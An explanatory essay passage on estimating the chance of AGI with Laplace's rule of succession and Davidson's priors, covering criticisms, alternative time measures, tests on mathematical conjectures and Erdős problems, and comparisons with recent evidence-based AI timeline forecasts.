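Halving α doubles n/α from 64 to 128. This nearly doubles the denominator and so nearly halves the chance when γ is 2, but it only raises the denominator from 364 to 428 when γ is 300. The criticism therefore weakens the time-invariant rule more, because that rule has no γ to limit the change. Replacing its one virtual success with half of one lowers its probability of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 11%.

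The difference grows over longer periods. At a first-trial probability of 1/100, using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%. But a forecaster who first chooses the chance of success in the first century, then sets the first-trial probability to match, will partly cancel this effect. In Davidson's example, that chance is about 50%. Half a virtual success then requires a first-trial probability near 1/50 instead of 1/100, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.0% instead of 8.9%.

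### Was the first guess really too high?

One reader of Davidson's report disputed online that Laplace's rule overestimates the chance of AGI, arguing that the founders of the field were very optimistic. In the Dartmouth proposal, they expected ten people to make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Davidson replied that this was some reason for a higher first-trial probability, but not for one as high as 50%. Even among the best examples he could find of rapid technological progress, milestones took more than 50 years on average, and his list left out the projects that failed. The proposal also forecast only an advance on one or more of these problems, which is much less than AGI.

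The result still depends on whose expectations we use. An optimist who in 1956 gave AGI an even chance of arriving within 20 years would have a B of 20. In 2020, with AGI still not built, that optimist should have put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 16%, which is close to Laplace's answer. The case for a lower figure therefore depends on trusting the record of comparable projects over the hopes of the people who started this one. That seems right, given how often researchers underestimate the difficulty of their own projects, but it is a judgment about evidence that doesn't follow from the formula.

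The same reader pointed out that if we rule out AGI before 2028, Laplace's rule gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, close to Davidson's overall estimate of 8%, which also accounts for growth in researchers and computing power. Davidson replied that the comparison was uneven, because he had ruled out AGI only up to the end of 2020 when estimating 8%. Ruling it out up to 2028 would lower his estimate to about 4%.

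The reader's best argument was that Davidson might be counting the failures twice. We call AGI highly ambitious partly because decades of research have not produced it. If that knowledge lowers the first-trial probability, and we then update on the same decades of failure, the final figure will be too low. Davidson thought AGI would have fairly been called highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would allow nearly all work to be automated. But he conceded that hindsight might have made his range too conservative. That risk is hard to rule out when choosing a prior after the fact, and it is a reason to take the upper end of his range seriously. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/100 more than doubles the chance of AGI by 2036.

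### If AGI never comes

Under Davidson's basic rule, Laplace's rule and the time-invariant rule, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, because the probability of continued failure approaches zero as the forecast period grows. In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative to Laplace's rule that leaves a positive probability that an unbroken record will continue forever.

Davidson allows for this by placing some initial weight on AGI being impossible and updating it as the years pass. Suppose that the weight is 20% in 1956 and that, if AGI is possible, its first-trial probability is 1/300. The chance of 64 years without AGI is 100% if it is impossible and 299/363, or 82%, if it is possible. By 2020 the weight on impossibility has therefore risen to

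0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82) = 23%.

The chance of AGI by 2036 is the remaining 77% multiplied by 4.2%, which comes to 3.2%. The reduction is modest because this forecaster never expected AGI by 2020, so its absence says little about whether it is possible. Higher first-trial probabilities lead to much larger changes:

| First-trial probability | Weight on "impossible" by 2020, starting from 20% | AGI by 2036, allowing for that weight | AGI by 2036, if it is certainly possible |
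|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

Past a certain point, greater optimism in 1956 leads to a lower forecast today. Someone who started with a first-trial probability of 1/10 should have been so surprised by 64 years of failure that they now think AGI is probably impossible. With Laplace's 1/2, the probability that AGI is impossible rises above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. Davidson considers such large updates implausible because humans already have general intelligence and most experts regard AGI as feasible in principle. He takes the size of the updates as strong evidence against first-trial probabilities above 1/20 and weak evidence against those above 1/100.

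The time-invariant rule cannot accommodate this correction. As B shrinks to zero, the probability that the rule would have assigned in 1956 to 64 years without AGI also shrinks to zero. Any initial weight on AGI being impossible, however small, then grows to 100%, and the forecast for 2036 drops from 20% to zero. A forecaster can still reduce the 20% by hand to allow for the possibility that AGI will never come, but the rule does not determine how large the reduction should be.

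## The case against a constant yearly chance

The rules of Laplace, Sevilla and Erdil, and Davidson all assume that AGI has the same unknown chance of arriving in every year of research. Critics object that researchers build on earlier findings, so the chance in 2026 isn't the same as it was in 1957. Under these rules, each year without AGI lowers the estimated chance for the next year, but if progress accumulates, that year's research can bring AGI closer.

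### Lottery tickets and light bulbs

One reader of Epoch's guide to Davidson's report called the model useless. The reader argued that the first attempts at any particular invention have practically no chance of success, and that later attempts do little better until the prerequisites are in place, when success soon becomes almost inevitable.

Another reader answered that studies of innovation often assume constant odds, treating each paper or patent like a lottery ticket. The critic replied that those studies count any success, such as a paper that others cite, while a forecast of AGI concerns one goal picked in advance. The other reader then gave the example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of plant materials as light bulb filaments. Carbonized cotton would have worked if he had tried it first, and each new material was as much of a gamble as the last.

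The critic thought this example covered only the last stage of the invention. Greek inventors could not have made an electric light in centuries of trying. By the early nineteenth century, expensive, short-lived electric lamps existed, and the first patent on an incandescent bulb came about 40 years before Edison's. A constant yearly chance may therefore describe a few years of searching once everything else is ready, but not the whole history of an invention. That seems right about light bulbs, but it doesn't settle whether AI researchers in 1956 were closer to the Greeks' position or to Edison's. A forecaster who can't tell has some reason to spread the chance of AGI over many years.

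### Choosing a clock

The unit of time cancels in the time-invariant rule only because years and months differ by a constant factor. A clock that speeds up or slows down relative to the calendar changes the answer. Suppose that the chance of AGI depends on how much research people do and not on how long they take. We should then measure T and t in researcher-years, the work of one researcher for one year, and the rule becomes

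chance of no AGI by 2036 = (total effort up to 2020) / (total effort up to 2036).

Davidson estimates that the field grows by about 11% a year, based on the number of peer-reviewed AI papers. If it has grown at that rate since 1956, the fraction is

(1.11^64 − 1) / (1.11^80 − 1) = 19%,

so the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 20% to 81%. The same 64 years of failure now count for little, because more than four-fifths of all the research up to 2036 would take place in the last 16 years.

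Oddly, the calculation behind the 81% implies that, with steady growth of 11%, the chance of success in the coming year settles at 1 − 1/1.11, or about 10%, and stays there even after a thousand years of failure. Davidson rejects this way of measuring time partly for that reason, and prefers to count percentage increases in total effort.

He supports the choice with a model of research by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers. Technology then improves at the rate

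dA/dt = δ L A^φ,

where δ is a constant and φ describes how earlier research affects later research. If φ is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier. If it is negative, new ones get harder to find. Provided φ is below 1, which Davidson thinks the history of research supports, A is proportional to R^m, where R is total researcher-years and m is 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% increase in R then improves the technology by a fixed percentage. With φ at 1/2, for example, the improvement is 2.01%.

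Davidson adds the assumption that each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. When total effort grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of these improvements, so the chance of AGI by 2036 returns to 20%. (It is 16% if we start counting from the total at the end of the first year, because early percentage increases are large.)

Researchers can therefore build on each other's work and still face a constant yearly chance. But the result depends on that added assumption, which Davidson defends by noting that our uncertainty about the effort required spans several orders of magnitude. If absolute improvements mattered instead, the yearly chance would not be constant.

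### Davidson's estimates

Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop one AI system, starting from one dollar's worth in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by a factor of 10^11, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on computation for its language model GPT-3. Together these amount to 17.7 tenfold increases in computation. Davidson expected between 3.3 and 6.3 more by 2036, depending on whether the largest budget reached $100 million or $100 billion. The time-invariant rule then gives a 16% to 26% chance of AGI by 2036.

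| Clock | Time-invariant rule | Davidson's central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 20% | 4% |
| Total researcher-years, growing 11% a year | 81% | Rejected |
| Percentage increases in total researcher-years | 20% | 8% |
| Percentage increases in the largest computation | 16–26% | 15% |

*Chance of AGI by 2036, seen from 2020.*

Davidson's estimates are lower because he starts from a low first-trial probability. They also respond to something that the time-invariant rule misses. He sets that probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as under calendar years. AI has grown much faster. At 11%, each calendar year contains about 2.5 years' worth of ordinary growth, which multiplies both the failures behind us and the trials ahead. With the 299 virtual years of failure from his central estimate, the chance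 by 2036 is

(2.5 × 16) / (299 + 2.5 × 64 + 2.5 × 16) = 8%.

Without the 299, the factor of 2.5 would cancel and leave 20%. The time-invariant rule gives the same forecast whether a field has always grown quickly or always grown slowly.

The 15% figure for computation is the most speculative of the three. Half of the weight in that figure goes to a late start date, when developers first used as much computation for one AI system as a human brain performs in two weeks.

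To combine the clocks, Davidson initially gives each of them 30% weight and gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that assigned a higher probability to AGI before 2020, which results in an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. A pessimistic set of choices, with no weight on computation and a first-trial probability of 1/1000, gives 1%, and an optimistic set gives 18%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of clock, and Davidson chose the weights by intuition.

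### When AGI takes many steps

The critic's objection that early attempts had no chance of success still applies to all of these clocks. Davidson suggests that anyone who agrees with it could start counting later, for example in 1966, though he admits that the chance would rise gradually rather than jump from zero in a single year.

He also simulated research as a sequence of steps of unknown difficulty that researchers must complete in order. In this model, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, climbs to a peak and slowly declines. He chose the difficulty of the steps so that the chance of AGI within the first century matched his basic rule. With ten steps, the yearly chance overtakes that of the basic rule after about 50 years of research, and by then the two agree within a factor of two.

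The two models agree because Davidson gives them only the fact that AGI has not arrived. After several decades, researchers might have completed every step but one, so the model with steps no longer rules out success in the near future. A forecaster who knows what remains will get a different answer. In one of Davidson's examples, three independent tasks remain unfinished after 64 years of effort on each. Laplace's rule gives each task a 20% chance of completion by 2036, but the chance of completing all three is only 0.8%. He warns that independence is a strong assumption, since it means that quick success on 997 other tasks would not change our estimate for the last three.

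So a forecaster who ignores progress loses little by assuming a constant chance. But the critic argues that we should not ignore progress, and the simulation can't test that claim. Davidson calls his defense inconclusive because he examined only a few kinds of sequential model.

### A test on mathematical conjectures

We can check these assumptions against data from mathematics, since we know when mathematicians posed and solved many problems. The yearly chance of 1/170 that Davidson used for conjectures comes from a list that AI Impacts compiled from Wikipedia. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the share still unsolved falls nearly exponentially, halving every 117 years. We would expect this pattern if every conjecture had the same chance of being solved each year, whatever its age.

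This supports a constant chance, but it is evidence against lowering the estimate much after years of failure. The time-invariant rule gives a 20-year-old conjecture a 4.8% chance of being solved in the next year and a 300-year-old one 0.3%, while the curve implies 0.6% for both. Bergal acknowledges that the data have biases. For example, people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, and especially hard problems may be more likely to become famous.

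In January 2023, Sempere began testing Laplace's rule on 206 open conjectures. In *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, he used each conjecture's age to calculate its chance of being solved, then simulated how many solutions to expect. If the real count falls well outside the simulated range, he plans to trust the rule less and to check whether the time-invariant version or extra virtual observations would fix the problem. The last column below shows how many solutions to expect from the same number of conjectures at the AI Impacts rate.

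| Period | Solutions expected under Laplace's rule (98% interval) | Solutions expected at the AI Impacts rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 4 to 18 | 3.6 |
| Five years | 9 to 27 | 6 |
| Ten years | 20 to 43 | 12 |

If mathematicians had continued at their historical pace, Laplace's rule would probably have predicted too many solutions. AI can now increase the number of solutions, so the rule could pass the test because its overestimate of the historical pace is offset by its failure to account for AI. The three-year period ended in January 2026, but Sempere's post still gave no count in August.

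A commenter on *An in-progress experiment* pointed out that anything that makes mathematicians more productive affects many conjectures at once. The test is therefore "a bit like a single draw" from the possible rates of progress rather than 206 separate draws, so Sempere's intervals are too narrow. Sempere agreed, though he still expected to learn something from the result. He also said he had come to like Laplace's rule a bit less, because it may miss the inner structure of whatever it predicts.

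### What AI has done to the rate

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859. At the start of 2026 it had been open for 167 years, so the chance of a solution within a year was 1/168, or 0.6%, under the time-invariant rule. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

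The solution of one old problem is weak evidence against the rule. Under the rule, we should expect about one solution a year among 168 problems of that age, and we are discussing this problem because someone solved it. The same selection affects most reports of AI's successes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that people announce successes and not failures, so we can't calculate a success rate. A faster pace of solutions across a list that includes unsolved problems is better evidence, because the list also counts the failures.

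Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps one such list, a website of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the site changed 111 problems from open to solved in the 20 months to August 2025, or between five and six a month. The online tracker *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 177 problems marked as resolved between September 2025 and mid-October 2026, or between 13 and 14 a month.

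AI probably explains much of the increase, but not all of it. The list was shorter in the earlier period, and a comment section that Bloom added in August 2025 drew in more people. In both periods some changes recorded old proofs that someone had rediscovered, and the tracker doesn't record which solutions came from AI. The pace has also been uneven, with 28 problems in January 2026 but only 34 from June to mid-October, possibly because the easiest problems were solved first.

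Trials on a fixed set of problems avoid some of this uncertainty. Quanta Magazine describes one in which a Google DeepMind system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty and gave five AI models a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. That 3%, from a single round of attempts, is about five times the yearly rate in the AI Impacts data, though the comparison is rough because the problems differ from those on the AI Impacts list.

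AI affects many problems at once, which makes it hard to judge Laplace's rule from Sempere's count, but we would expect this if the rate has changed. A long record of slow progress is less informative once the tools have improved this much. The same could be true of AGI if AI is speeding up AI research.

### Forecasts that use evidence of progress

Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close AI systems are to AGI, which he acknowledges some people consider the most important evidence available. In 2021 he thought this evidence would lower the forecast for the next few years, because the best systems were still far from AGI. Many forecasters now think it raises the forecast.

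The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to measure how quickly AI is taking over the work of AI developers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe three sources of evidence: the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers. They favor the last, and extrapolate the speedup to the point where AI could replace the programmers altogether.

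Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define such a researcher as a system so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

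Ege Erdil, who helped devise the time-invariant rule, expects a longer wait but does not rely on the rule either. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Time-invariant rule for AGI over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | 1.5% |
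| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | 1.5% |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 | 17% |

The events in the table differ. A superhuman AI researcher might be unable to do many other jobs, so it could arrive before AGI in Davidson's sense. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as hard as matching people at them, although Davidson also requires AGI to cost no more than a human. Full automation is probably also harder than AGI, since it may include physical work. If so, Erdil's median for AGI would be earlier than 2040, and further from the rule's 2097.

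If we treat the rule as a prior, a forecast of 50% by 2040 means raising the probability from 17%, which requires evidence of progress about five times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. A forecast of 50% by the end of 2027 means raising it from 1.5%, which requires a factor of about 65. METR's estimate alone is weak support for so large a change, because METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A factor of five is much easier to justify, given AI's progress since 2020.
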